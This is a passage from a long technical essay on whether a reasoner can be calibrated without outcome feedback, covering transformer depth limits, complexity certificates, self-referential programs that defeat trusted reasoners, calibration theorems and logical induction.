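In Li and colleagues' version of the construction behind the gains, a transformer that writes T tokens can imitate any circuit with T gates. Each token is the output of one gate. To produce the next token, the transformer looks up which two earlier values the next gate needs, fetches them from the text, and combines them. Its first layer can therefore read any value already written, even one from deep inside the circuit. This also explains why, in an experiment by Wei and colleagues, a model told to write a row of dots before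 answering did no better than one that answered directly. The dots took up as much space as written working but held no intermediate results.

These positive results also rest on assumptions. Li and colleagues allow a different set of parameters for each input length. Merrill and Sabharwal idealise how a transformer selects and normalises information, and note that running a large model for so many steps would often be impractical. Both papers show that suitable parameters exist, but training may not find them.

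Li and colleagues therefore trained small transformers on the card problem for a million steps, with 64 new examples in each. Networks that wrote out the row after each rearrangement did well. To check that these networks weren't just benefiting from more informative examples, the researchers trained others to predict the same intermediate rows without reading them back. The accuracy of those networks mostly stayed around 20%, which is what guessing a number from one to five would give.

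A network that is right 20% of the time could still be calibrated if it gave each of the five possible answers a probability of 20%. Those probabilities would be accurate but have no resolution, like Ada's "60%" for every claim. The limit on a single pass prevents the network from being justifiably confident of the right answer to every instance, but it doesn't force the network to be overconfident.

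### How much fits into a fixed depth

The theorems concern problems of unlimited size, but Marcus's SHA-1 sentence is a single problem of fixed size. A commenter on *llms and computation complexity* pointed out that someone could build a network with 500 copies of a section that computes SHA-1. The network would be enormous, but it would complete the sentence in one pass. Marcus accepted the point and said that he can similarly multiply numbers up to 20 in his head in one step but needs paper for larger ones.

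Tracking the cards takes surprisingly few layers. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) proves that a transformer with 4 log₂ n + 5 layers, where the logarithm is rounded up to a whole number, can be built to follow n rearrangements. So 32 layers are enough for 64 rearrangements, and 80 layers, the depth of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, are enough for 262,144. The paper gives higher figures, 107 and about 440,000, because it leaves out the rounding.

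They also trained transformers with between 6 and 24 layers on 100 million lists of up to 1,024 rearrangements, using the 60 of the 120 that amount to an even number of swaps. For each depth, they recorded the longest list on which the best network was still at least 95% accurate. The line they fitted to the results was:

layers = 4.8 log₂ n − 15.8

On this line, 6 layers can handle about 23 rearrangements and 24 layers about 313, so doubling the length of the list takes about five more layers. Widening the networks, which gives each token more numbers, helped much less. At 6 layers, going from 128 to 1,024 numbers per token raised the length they could handle only from about 9 to about 30.

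A 24-layer network that follows 313 rearrangements in a single pass does a lot of successive work, but that work happens between layers and doesn't appear in the written output. In the 2025 paper, Merrill and Sabharwal mostly study transformers that repeat the same block of layers. Running one block ten times is the same computation as running ten identical blocks in a row, though an engineer would call the first iteration and the second a single pass. "Without iteration" can therefore describe how a computation is laid out without implying that it has no successive steps.

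The theorems also concern worst cases. A pass that fails on some instances of a problem may succeed on most of them, which may be enough. The card problem is unusual because random lists are as hard as any others. To disguise any list as a random one, someone could insert a random shuffle and its reversal between each pair of neighbours, add one more random shuffle at the end, and merge each inserted shuffle or reversal with the original rearrangement next to it. Undoing the final shuffle on the answer to the disguised list gives the answer to the original. A pass that succeeded on 95% of random lists could therefore solve any particular list with 95% probability.

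These results are hard to apply to the tasks Zhu had in mind. Planning means finding actions that lead from a given state to a goal, and Merrill and Sabharwal list it among the problems that a single pass can't solve in general. For planning in its general form, the limit doesn't even depend on an unproved conjecture. But many particular planning problems are easy, and nobody has measured the serial depth of designing a spacecraft. Marcus said he didn't know how to evaluate the complexity of the problems he worried about most, such as making discoveries in nanotechnology or making billions of dollars in financial markets.

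### Results stored by training

Depth doesn't limit a network that has already stored the answer. If somebody had published the result of applying SHA-1 to "abc123" 500 times, and a model had learned it in training, the model could complete Marcus's second sentence as easily as the first. One commenter noted that people who repeat a calculation often enough also remember the result and stop working it out. Marcus thought memory was unlikely to have helped GPT-4 with his matrix because he had picked the entries at random.

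Training can store methods as well as answers. There are 60³⁰⁰ possible lists of 300 rearrangements in the 2025 experiments, so the networks had almost certainly never seen the long lists they got right and must have learned a method for the task. They learned it from 100 million examples with correct answers, as training repeatedly adjusted their parameters to reduce their errors. Their single pass relies on a great deal of earlier feedback, like the strong chess player's quick move.

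The word "novel" in Zhu's definition therefore needs care. A list of cards that nobody has seen before is new, but the network has practised following such lists millions of times. Success on a new list is little evidence of whether the network could handle a new kind of task at the first attempt.

Training also fails to find some methods that would fit in the network. Marcus doubted that a model could learn SHA-1 through ordinary training, even if it were large enough to compute it. Training makes many small changes that each bring the output a little closer to the right answer. But a version of SHA-1 with one small mistake produces a completely different hash, so an almost correct network would score no better than a completely wrong one, and the scores wouldn't show which changes were improvements.

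### Answers without written steps

In tests, language models mostly fail well before the theoretical limits. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) compared models that reason at length before answering with models that do little or no reasoning. Both groups were excellent at addition. On multiplication, division and powers, no model without reasoning scored above 60% on a measure of how close the answers were. The reasoning models did better, but used 5,000 to 30,000 tokens on a single calculation.

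Since multiplication is in TC⁰, a transformer doesn't, in principle, need more layers to multiply longer numbers. The poor scores suggest that training didn't find a good method, or that the networks were too small for the method they needed. The scores are not evidence that multiplication takes too many successive steps for one pass.

Language models make mistakes even in addition when the numbers are long. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) asked models such as GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to add two numbers and write only the answer. With 20-digit numbers, most already made a noticeable share of errors, and only a version of Gemini that could run programs stayed close to perfect. However, asking for only the answer doesn't guarantee a single pass, because Gemini 2.5 Pro reasons before it replies, and any model that writes a long number can use its earlier digits when choosing the next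 ones.

In a test with medical calculations, *How Robust Are Large Language Models for Clinical Numeracy?* (2026) varied the number of operations from one to three. Accuracy changed as follows for four of the 14 models:

| Model | One operation | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 95.5% | 84.5% | 68.0% |
| Qwen3-reasoning | 96.0% | 94.0% | 93.0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 96.5% | 92.5% | 88.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 65.0% | 64.5% | 27.5% |

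If Qwen3 had a 95.5% chance of getting each operation right, independently of the others, it would solve about 87% of the three-step problems. It solved only 68%, so combining the operations seems to cause additional errors. Three operations are few compared with the dozens of layers in a model like this, which again suggests that the errors come from what the model has learned rather than from too little depth. The version trained for reasoning lost only three points, but DeepSeek-R1-Distill was also trained for reasoning and fell the furthest, so such training doesn't always help.

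Writing the steps down removes the limit on depth, but it does not ensure a correct answer, because each step is another chance to make a mistake. In *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026) gave models arithmetic procedures with every step spelled out. Average accuracy fell from 63% on five-step procedures to 20% on 95-step ones. Although the models could generate text as they worked, some stopped early, skipped steps or never gave an answer.

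Questions that combine facts are a more direct test of novelty. To name the capital of the country where Marie Curie was born, a model has to get from Curie to Poland and then from Poland to Warsaw. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) studied questions that chain two to four facts, including cases where a model gets each fact right separately but the combined question wrong. With ordinary language models, it is hard to know whether a correct answer comes from combining facts or from a combination already in the training data.

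In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by training an eight-layer transformer from scratch on invented facts, which they divided into two groups. The network learned every fact individually, but the combined questions in its training data used only facts from the first group. The researchers then tested it on new combinations.

When both facts came from the first group, the network eventually got every new combination right. Later in training, it also improved on questions where only the first step used a fact from the second group. But when the second step used one of those facts, accuracy stayed near chance no matter how long training continued. The network could produce the fact when prompted for it directly, but couldn't use it as the second step of an inference.

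Zhang and colleagues found the reason by looking inside the network. The lower layers computed the middle term, the equivalent of Poland, by about the fifth layer. The upper layers then had to use that result to look up the second fact. If that fact had only ever appeared on its own, the lower layers had always done the lookup, and the upper layers had learned only to turn the result into an output. The fact was therefore stored in layers that the computation had already passed.

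The researchers fixed this by making the top four layers share parameters with the bottom four and running the whole network twice, so that the middle term was fed back into the bottom layers. The network then succeeded on every kind of combination they tested, including those where neither fact had ever been part of a combined question.

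## Answers that can be checked and answers that cannot

A reasoner that has finished a long computation still has to decide how far to trust the result. For some results this is easy. Someone who factors 8051 by dividing it by each prime in turn fails 22 times before finding that it equals 83 × 97, but checking that answer takes only one multiplication.

The check works equally well however the reasoner found the numbers. One person might notice that 8051 is 90² − 7², or (90 − 7) × (90 + 7), and another might just guess. A slip in the multiplication could let a wrong pair through, but only if it produced exactly 8051. When the planner described earlier drafted a million plans, most of those that passed its check were bad, but a reasoner looking for factors can guess wrong a million times and still be nearly certain of the pair that passes.

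The gap between finding factors and checking them widens as numbers get longer. Scott Aaronson's essay *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) compares the two tasks for numbers of n digits. Checking factors with the multiplication taught in schools takes about n² steps. The number of steps in the fastest known factoring method grows roughly like 2 to the power of the cube root of n, which eventually exceeds any fixed power of n. Much internet encryption depends on this difference, though nobody has proved that a fast factoring method doesn't exist.

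### Evidence for "yes" and evidence for "no"

Complexity theorists call a piece of evidence like "83 × 97" a certificate. The class P is about how quickly a computer can solve a problem. Two other classes of yes-or-no problems are about how quickly it can check an answer:

- NP contains the problems in which every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check within the kind of time limit that defines P, some fixed power of the question's length.
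- coNP contains the problems in which every "no" has one.

Everything in P is also in NP and coNP, because a computer can check either answer by solving the problem again.

Suppose a host has 100 possible guests and many rules, such as "invite at least one of Ann, Ben and Carla" and "don't invite both Ben and Dan". She wants to know whether any guest list obeys all the rules. If one does, the list itself is proof, since anyone can check it against each rule. If none does, the obvious way to show it is to try all 2¹⁰⁰ lists, which would take about 40 trillion years at a billion lists a second.

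Some impossible sets of rules have a short proof that they are impossible, for instance when a few of the rules contradict each other. Whether all of them do is an open question, equivalent to whether NP and coNP are equal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* describes the belief that the two classes differ as widespread. If they do differ, some impossible sets of rules will have only extremely long proofs, whatever proof format the host accepts.

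One answer to a question can take far more data to prove than the opposite answer. In 2016 the computer scientists Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek studied ways of colouring whole numbers red or blue so that no three numbers of the same colour satisfy a² + b² = c². Such a colouring exists for the numbers from 1 to 7,824, and the list of colours, about a kilobyte of data, proves it. None exists for the numbers from 1 to 7,825, and their proof of that filled about 200 terabytes.

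A "no" answer can also be quick to check. For example, 8051 has no factor between 2 and 80, and the certificate is again 83 × 97. A computer can quickly verify that both numbers are prime, and a number has only one factorisation into primes. Factoring problems of this kind are therefore in both NP and coNP, even though nobody knows a fast way to solve them.

Mathematical proofs are certificates too, since a reader can check that each line follows from earlier ones. In a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, the logician Kurt Gödel considered how to decide whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols. A computer could try all 2ⁿ strings of symbols, but for n = 1,000 this would take far longer than the age of the universe. Gödel knew of no proof that a much faster method was impossible. He wrote that if a machine needed only about n or n² steps, a mathematician could choose a very large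 n and, if the machine found no proof, would have no reason to think further about the problem.

The general form of Gödel's question is whether P and NP are the same. If they are, a reasoner can confirm a "no" almost as quickly as a "yes", by running the fast method and finding nothing. Nearly all complexity theorists assume they are different.

### Searching and finding nothing

A reasoner without outcome feedback can reach high confidence with little computation in any answer that has a short certificate. Its confidence in an answer without one depends on how good its search was. Suppose the host thinks there is a 50% chance that a suitable guest list exists, and that her search has a 90% chance of finding one if it does. If the search fails, the chance that a list exists falls to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.5), or about 9%. If a second, independent search of equal reliability also fails, the chance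 falls to about 1%.

She may have no good grounds for the figure of nine in ten. When her search finds no list, she can't tell whether it missed one or there was none to find. Repeating the search won't help if her method always overlooks the same kind of list. She could test the method by choosing a guest list first, writing rules that the list obeys, and seeing whether the method finds it. This would give her a record of successes and failures without outside help, but the puzzles she makes up may be easier than the one she needs to solve.

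The operating system in Zhu's example raises the same difficulty. The programmer can demonstrate a bug by pointing to an input that makes the system crash, but "no serious bugs" is a claim about every possible input. Unlike the host, who has to work with the rules she has, the programmer can choose which program to write, and so can look for one whose correctness has a manageable proof.

### A program that does the opposite

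For some problems, no single format of certificate can prove every correct "no" answer. One example is the question of whether a program eventually stops. A record of the run proves that it does, but if the program runs forever, no finite part of the run shows this. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no general method can decide which programs stop.

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, use the idea behind Turing's proof to build a question that defeats a given reasoner. The reasoner is a program, A, which reads other programs and answers "stops", "doesn't stop" or "don't know". In the simplest version, A always finishes and always gives the same answer to the same question. A second program, which we can call G, works as follows:

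1. G runs A on the text of G. (A theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene guarantees that a programmer can write a program that uses its own text.)
2. If A answers "stops", G goes into an endless loop.
3. If A answers anything else, G stops at once.

If A answers "stops", G loops, and if A answers "doesn't stop", G stops, so A is wrong either way. If A never errs, it must therefore answer "don't know". G then stops, and anyone who is sure that A never errs can work this out in a few lines.

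The full proof also covers reasoners that sometimes run forever or answer at random. Here G takes two inputs, a program P and a record of A's run on P. G checks whether A could have taken each step in the record. If so, and if the record ends with A answering that P stops on every input, G runs P on the same two inputs and puts "Not" in front of the output. Otherwise it returns 0.

If A never errs, G always stops, because it only runs programs that A has correctly approved. Suppose there were a record of A approving G. Given its own text and that record, G would have to produce an output identical to that same output with "Not" in front, which is impossible. So no such record exists, and A can't approve G even by a lucky random choice.

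Panigrahy and Sharan state the result in terms of three properties, which they define strictly:

- A system is accurate if it never makes a false claim, though it may abstain. If it answers at random, every answer it has any chance of giving must be correct.
- A group of people trust the system if each of them assumes that it is accurate.
- The system reasons at human level if, whenever a person has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has some chance of solving that problem too.

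They prove that no system can have all three properties, whether the task is judging if programs stop, planning, or deciding whether a path connects two points in a network. The result covers planning because a running program resembles a puzzle in which each step is a move and stopping is the goal. An accurate and trusted system must therefore abstain on some planning problem even though there is a short proof that no plan works.

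In the network problem, the system could always find the answer by exhaustive search, so the limit is on its speed. The proof uses a program that stops only if A answers that the program won't stop within T steps. If A gave that answer in appreciably fewer than T steps, the program would stop in time and A would be wrong. A must therefore run for nearly T steps or abstain. But a person who trusts A can show in a few lines that the program won't stop within T steps, no matter how large T is. Under some further conditions on A, the argument extends to almost any question about what a program does, such as whether it ever enters a harmful state.

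The person's proof starts from the premise that A never errs. A could also prove that if it never errs, then G stops. But if A used the premise and answered "stops", G would loop and the premise would be false. The person can use the premise without making it false because G doesn't react to what the person thinks. If A does make mistakes, the person's premise is false and the conclusion may be too. The theorem's claim that people can solve something A can't therefore depends on an assumption about A that they may be unable to justify.

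### Certainty and calibrated confidence

Under this definition, a single false claim makes a system inaccurate, whereas Zhu's reasoner may occasionally be wrong as long as its confidence allows for it. Panigrahy and Sharan don't consider a system that errs at a known rate over a class of questions. They prove a version of the theorem for what they call a calibrated system, but they use "calibrated" in an unusual sense.

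In this version, both A and the programs it judges may behave randomly. If the probability p that A answers "stops" about a program is above zero, that program must stop with a probability within 0.25 of p. The same rule applies to "doesn't stop".

The program that defeats A runs A repeatedly on the program's own text to estimate how often A answers "stops". It loops if the estimate is above half and stops if it is below. The program's chance of stopping therefore differs from p by at least 0.4, whatever p is. A can satisfy the rule only by never answering "stops", and then the program stops at least 99% of the time. Panigrahy and Sharan conclude that A must always abstain, though their definition would also let it answer "doesn't stop" in up to about a quarter of its runs.

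This rule is much stricter than ordinary calibration because it applies to each program separately. A can have at most about a 25% chance of giving a wrong answer on any ordinary program, meaning one that either certainly stops or certainly doesn't. A reasoner that gave firm answers about 1,000 programs, each with 99.9% confidence, and got one wrong would break the rule, even though it would be perfectly calibrated in the usual sense.

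The theorem is therefore compatible with Zhu's reasoner if the reference class is broad. Among 1,000 claims held at 99% confidence, ten can be false, and a claim about G can be one of them. But the theorem does rule out justified high confidence on every question, however strange, which is one way to read Zhu's "arbitrarily novel and complex".

A class made up entirely of hostile questions is more troublesome. Suppose each program in the class reads the reasoner's stated probability that the program will stop, then loops if the figure is 50% or more and stops if it is lower. The best the reasoner can do is alternate between figures just above and just below 50%. If we count all of these as "about 50%", the reasoner is calibrated but has no resolution. The method in *Logical Induction* (2016) behaves much like this when it assigns probabilities to claims about its own future probabilities.

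Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, describe an idealised device that avoids the contradiction by answering at random. The device answers whether a given program outputs 1 with a probability above p, and either answer is allowed when the probability is exactly p. Suppose a program queries the device about whether the program itself outputs 1 more than half the time, then outputs 1 if the answer is no and 0 if the answer is yes. If the device answers by tossing a fair coin, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time, so neither answer is a mistake. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) finds that a fair coin toss is the only consistent response in this example.

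Answering "stops" exactly half the time doesn't work against Panigrahy and Sharan's program. The program can't determine whether A's frequency of answering "stops" is above or below half, so it usually keeps running A forever. The device described by Fallenstein and colleagues avoids this problem because its guarantee covers only programs that are certain to finish.

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) finds a similar boundary for methods that estimate probabilities from informal arguments. It uses a self-referring statement to show that no such method can assign probability 1 to every true statement, but it reports no similar obstacle to assigning every true statement a probability above 0.

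### How far these limits reach

*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) sorts arguments that language models can't produce language at a human level by the kind of limit proposed. The task might be impossible for any computer (computability) or take too long (complexity). A model might need too much data to learn it (learnability) or be unable to represent it (representation capacity). The last kind of argument is that human language isn't the product of computation, which Guerzhoy calls a category error. For computability and complexity, he separates claims that a limit exists from claims that it may exist.

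Guerzhoy classifies the argument from Gödel's theorems as a definite claim about computability. He adds that it often implies a category error, since the physicist Roger Penrose thought human thinking might be a process no ordinary computer could carry out. Guerzhoy's categories also fit the arguments about reasoning without trials, although he doesn't discuss these.

| Argument | Type of limit | Basis |
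|---|---|---|
| G does the opposite of what A answers | Computability | Proved, for reasoners that never err |
| The same trick with a limit of T steps | Complexity | Proved, for reasoners that never err |
| Some "no" answers have no short certificate | Complexity | Depends on NP and coNP being different |
| One pass can't track arbitrarily long lists of rearrangements | Representation capacity | Depends on TC⁰ and NC¹ being different |
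| Ordinary training wouldn't find a way to compute SHA-1 | Learnability | Informal argument |

The first four arguments concern the worst case, and none shows that a reasoner would fail on the questions people want answered. Guerzhoy makes the same criticism of a 2024 argument by Iris van Rooij and colleagues, who claimed to have proved that systems like language models can't learn human-like intelligence from data. According to Guerzhoy, they proved only that such systems can't learn certain functions, which may not include human language.

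Panigrahy and Sharan accept that a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. But they argue that programs might well query a general-purpose system about themselves, and that extending A to handle G only creates a new system with its own version of G.

Competition between reasoners is a more familiar source of such questions. Fallenstein and colleagues discuss Matching Pennies, in which two players each choose heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match while the other wins if they differ. If both players are deterministic programs that have read each other's code, they can't both predict correctly, because one would use its prediction to match and the other would use its prediction to differ. Zhu's trillion-dollar investor might meet rivals who profit by predicting its trades, but a spacecraft engineer has less to worry about because predictions don't affect Mars.

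A reasoner also loses little by abstaining if it rarely has to. The theorem requires A to abstain on at least one question but doesn't establish how common such questions are. However, a system that answers "don't know" to everything is perfectly accurate in this sense, so an accurate system's usefulness depends on how often it gives some other answer.

People face the same limit. A version of G could show Ada its text, loop if she answers "stops", and stop if she says anything else. If Ada never errs, she can't answer "stops", but Ben, who is watching, can see that the program will stop. Penrose and the philosopher John Lucas argued that people can recognise truths of this kind that machines can't. A central objection is that their argument requires people to know that their own reasoning is sound, and people can't be certain of that. Panigrahy and Sharan say they aren't arguing that human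 reasoning is superior in general.

Guerzhoy uses the existence of people to challenge some complexity arguments. If physical processes produced beings who use language, and producing such beings is intractable unless P equals NP, then either P equals NP or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. He thinks anyone forced to choose should prefer the first. But they could both be false, because intractability results describe how the time needed grows over all instances of a problem, and evolution had to solve only one.

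## Whether calibration is possible when outcomes are never seen

A reasoner can be right about most questions and still not know how often it is right. Suppose it has a method for answering a new kind of question, and the method is right 90% of the time in one possible world and 60% of the time in another. The reasoner can observe no difference between the two worlds, because the questions and the working look the same and every check gives the same result. It therefore states the same average confidence in both.

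Suppose a reasoner never sees outcomes and can't tell whether it is right 90% of the time or 60%. If it reports 90% confidence, it is either calibrated or 30 points too confident. If it reports 75%, it is off by 15 points either way. No figure guarantees a smaller error, because any figure is at least 15 points from one of the two rates. Picking a figure at random for each question doesn't help, because the average of the picks is also at least 15 points from one of them.

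An error of this size can reverse a decision. If acting on a right answer gains $1 and acting on a wrong one loses $3, acting pays only when more than 75% of the answers are right. Someone who acts on every answer gains 60 cents per question on average in the 90% world and loses 60 cents in the 60% world.

To be calibrated without seeing outcomes, the reasoner needs a premise that excludes one of the worlds. The dispute is over what could justify it. Several theorems seem to allow calibration under weaker assumptions, so it matters what each assumes about feedback.

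### A forecaster who expects to be calibrated

Dawid (1982) proved in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* that a coherent forecaster expects to be calibrated. She is coherent if her probabilities obey the laws of probability, so nobody can offer her a set of bets that she considers fair but is certain to lose. In Dawid's setting, she gives a probability of rain each evening and knows by the next evening whether it rained. She starts with a single probability distribution over everything that could happen and updates it as the outcomes arrive.

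A tester picks a set of days, such as all those on which she said about 30%, or those that follow a rainy day. He may choose them using anything she knew the evening before, but not the outcome of the day itself, because that would let him pick only dry days. He then compares the share of rainy days in the set with her average forecast for those days. According to her own distribution, the difference shrinks to zero with probability 1 as the number of days grows.

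The proof works because she can't expect her forecasts to be too high or too low on average. If rain counts as 1 and no rain as 0, a forecast of 30% is too low by 0.7 when it rains and too high by 0.3 when it doesn't. By her own probabilities, these errors average zero (0.3 × 0.7 − 0.7 × 0.3). The same holds every day, whatever happened before, so the errors tend to cancel. After n days her average error is typically no more than 1/(2√n), which is half a percentage point after 10,000 days.

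All of this holds only under her own probabilities. In a comment printed with Dawid's paper, the statistician Joseph Kadane described a person who is sure it will rain on every odd-numbered day and no even-numbered day. This person is coherent and so expects perfect calibration, but Kadane thought the forecasts would prove wrong within days.

Dawid saw his theorem as a problem for the theory of coherence. Suppose the forecaster names a temperature each day that she thinks the day's maximum has a 50% chance of exceeding, and 80% of the maximums exceed it. Most people would conclude that she guesses too low. But under her own distribution, each day was like an independent toss of a fair coin, so she has to attribute the record to bad luck. She can't coherently correct her future forecasts for it, because she already knew the record so far when she made each forecast. Dawid thought that forecasters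 should make such corrections anyway. Kadane replied that her distribution must already include how she would respond to every possible record, and that nobody could really write down such a distribution.

Dawid's theorem also requires outcome feedback. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, considered a forecaster who gets none. They assumed she treats the events as exchangeable, meaning that her probabilities depend on how many occur but not on which ones. She then expects to be calibrated if and only if she also considers the events independent, so that learning one outcome wouldn't change her probability for the next.

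The answers in the two-worlds example don't meet this condition. A reasoner that considers both worlds equally likely gives each answer a 75% chance of being right. If it learned that one answer was right, the 90% world would become more likely, and its confidence in the next answer would rise to 78%. Without feedback, it can be sure that it won't be calibrated, because it will keep saying 75% and the true share of right answers will be either 90% or 60%. Feedback would soon solve this problem. After 20 questions with 18 right answers, the odds in favour of the 90% world would be about 92 to 1, and the reasoner's confidence in the next answer would be 89.7%.

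J. Michael Harrison argued in *Independence and Calibration in Decision Analysis* (1977) that people who are unsure of their own calibration never see any two events as independent. Dawid's examples of seemingly unrelated quantities include the height of the Eiffel Tower and the population of the Soviet Union. If the same person estimates both, a bad mistake about the tower is a reason to doubt the population figure. So without outcomes, a coherent reasoner can expect to be calibrated on a new kind of question only if it is already sure how reliable it is.

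### An opponent who reads the forecast

Dawid doubted that any coherent forecaster could be calibrated whatever the weather did, but he didn't rule it out. Oakes (1985) proved in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* that none could be. In his proof, the weather responds to the forecast. For example, a forecast of 30% makes the chance of rain 80%.

Belot (2013), in *Failure of Calibration is Typical*, gives a simpler version, which he credits to Oakes and Dawid. An opponent who controls the weather reads each forecast, makes it snow if the forecast chance of snow is below 50%, and keeps it dry otherwise. The forecaster's average forecast is therefore at least 50 points away from the actual frequency of snow, both on the days she forecasts below 50% and on the other days.

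The forecaster sees every outcome and can respond to it, but she can still fail Belot's test if her rule is deterministic, meaning that the same record always leads to the same forecast. Programs that do the opposite of what a reasoner predicts work in the same way. Unlike the reasoner, though, the forecaster can't pass by alternating between 49% and 51%, because Belot's test puts those forecasts in different groups.

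The weather doesn't respond to forecasts, and a rule that fails on some sequences may do well on the ones that occur. Belot argued that the failures are more than rare exceptions. The argument can be illustrated with a game in which Ada and Ben take turns adding as many days as they like to a weather record. Ada wants the forecaster to be calibrated, and Ben wants to prevent it. Whatever Ada writes, Ben can add enough days of contrary weather on each turn to push the average error in one of the groups back to 25 points, so the error never settles at zero. Topologists call a set of sequences negligible if a player in Ben's position can always keep the finished sequence out of it. In this sense, the set of sequences on which any given forecaster is calibrated is negligible.

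But a set that is negligible in this sense can still have a high probability. The sequences of coin tosses in which the share of heads settles at one half are also negligible in this sense, yet a fair coin produces one of them with probability 1. Belot's result therefore doesn't show that forecasters usually fail.

### Random forecasts

In 1998 Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra found that a forecaster can beat the opponent by choosing forecasts partly at random. She assigns a probability to each possible forecast, then draws one. The opponent may know her method and the whole record, but must choose the weather before seeing the draw. She can then be calibrated in the long run on every sequence, with probability 1. *A Geometric Proof of Calibration* (Mannor and Stoltz, 2010) proves this in about ten lines. If the opponent could see the forecast first, randomising wouldn't help.

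One such rule has the forecaster use only multiples of 10% and keep a running total for each. When she forecasts a 40% chance of rain, for example, she adds 0.6 to the total for 40% if it rains and subtracts 0.4 if it doesn't. A positive total means that it has rained more often than forecast on those days, and a negative total means that it has rained less often. The total for 0% can't be negative and the total for 100% can't be positive. So either some percentage has a total of zero, and she forecasts that, or there are two neighboring percentages where the lower has a positive total and the higher has a negative one.

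Suppose the total for 40% is +6 and the total for 50% is −3. She says 40% with probability one third and 50% with probability two thirds. Rain would increase the error at 40% and reduce it at 50%, and dry weather would do the reverse. With these probabilities, the two effects nearly cancel on average, whatever the weather does. The remainder comes mostly from the gap between 40% and 50%, so a finer scale reduces it.

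The rule doesn't use air pressure, clouds or any other knowledge of the weather. Satopää (2017) notes in *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* that the forecaster needs to know almost nothing about the outcome beforehand. But she has to learn every outcome afterwards to update her totals, and she needs many outcomes. Under the bound Mannor and Stoltz prove, halving the error can take about eight times as many days when there are two possible outcomes.

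Forecasts calibrated in this way may have little resolution. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (Jain and Perchet, 2026) compares three sets of forecasts for the same ten days, five of them rainy. Each set gives one probability of rain for five of the days and a different one for the other five. The table adds three scores, and lower is better for all of them. The calibration score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the share of rainy days among the days given that forecast. The refinement score is the average squared difference between that share and the outcome. These two scores add up to the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome.

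| Forecasts | Share of rainy days in each group | Calibration score | Refinement score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 20% | 80% and 20% | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 60% and 40% | 60% and 40% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 100% and 0% | 80% and 20% | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

The perfectly calibrated forecasts of 60% and 40% have a worse Brier score than the overconfident forecasts of 100% and 0%, because their resolution is lower. *Calibeating* (2022) gives this as a reason to doubt that calibration is the right test of expertise.

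Foster and Vohra showed that a forecaster can use outcomes to become calibrated without knowing anything about the subject. Zhu's reasoner knows a lot but never sees outcomes, so it would have to be calibrated from its knowledge alone.

### Betting on unproved statements

In mathematics, a reasoner can find out whether some of its guesses were right just by thinking longer. *Logical Induction* turns this into a theory of calibration under logical uncertainty. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) explains the theory as a stock market. Each mathematical statement is a stock worth $1 if true and nothing if false. The reasoner's probability for a statement is the price at which it has to buy and sell the stock. If it gives Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) a probability of 98%,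 a share costs 98 cents. Each day, a separate procedure called the deductive process publishes more proved statements.

The traders are computer programs that read the prices and place orders. A trader exploits the market if its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses stay limited. For example, suppose a share of "1 + 1 = 2" always costs 50 cents and a trader buys one every day. Once the proof appears, each share is worth $1, so the trader gains 50 cents a day, and it never risked more than it had spent before the proof. A market is a logical inductor if no trader that runs reasonably fast (in polynomial time) can exploit it.

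*Logical Induction* proves that such markets exist and gives an algorithm for running one. Each day, the algorithm combines a growing list of traders into a single trader and searches for prices at which this trader would not buy or sell anything. The algorithm is far too slow for practical use.

A logical inductor can learn a pattern before the proofs arrive. For example, a slow program might always output 0, 1 or 2, although no general proof of this exists. Running the program proves it for a particular input, but may take an enormous amount of time. If the market kept the statements about individual inputs cheap, a trader could buy them and profit when the proofs arrived, so their prices must eventually approach $1 long before the proofs appear. The paper compares this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy verifying enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims to start trusting the later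 ones.

The basic calibration theorem applies to a sequence of statements that a program can list quickly and that the deductive process eventually proves or disproves. Suppose the market prices infinitely many of these statements at around 80 cents. If the share of true statements among those priced this way approaches a limit, that limit is around 80%.

The share of true statements may never settle. Suppose the statements come in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. Every statement in a cluster claims that the same digit of π is even, with a different digit for each cluster, and the digits are too far along to compute. A good reasoner would give each statement a probability of 50%. But every cluster is about nine times as large as all the earlier ones together, so at least 90% or so of the statements so far are true when a true cluster ends, and at most about 10% are true when a false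 one ends. The reasoner looks badly calibrated nearly all the time, although it couldn't have chosen better probabilities.

A stronger theorem covers sequences like this, but only if a program can work out whether each earlier statement was true before the market prices the next one. The market's average error then shrinks to zero, even if the share of true statements keeps fluctuating. If this feedback comes too late, the prices may be pure guesswork, according to the paper.

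Prices can become calibrated even when the answers come late, if the truth of the statements looks random to every fast method. For example, a distant digit of π is a 7 about one time in ten. If no fast method can predict which digits are 7s, the price of each such claim settles at about 10 cents before anyone computes the digit. If the price stayed higher or lower, a trader could profit by selling or buying many shares and waiting for the proofs.

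### Proofs as feedback

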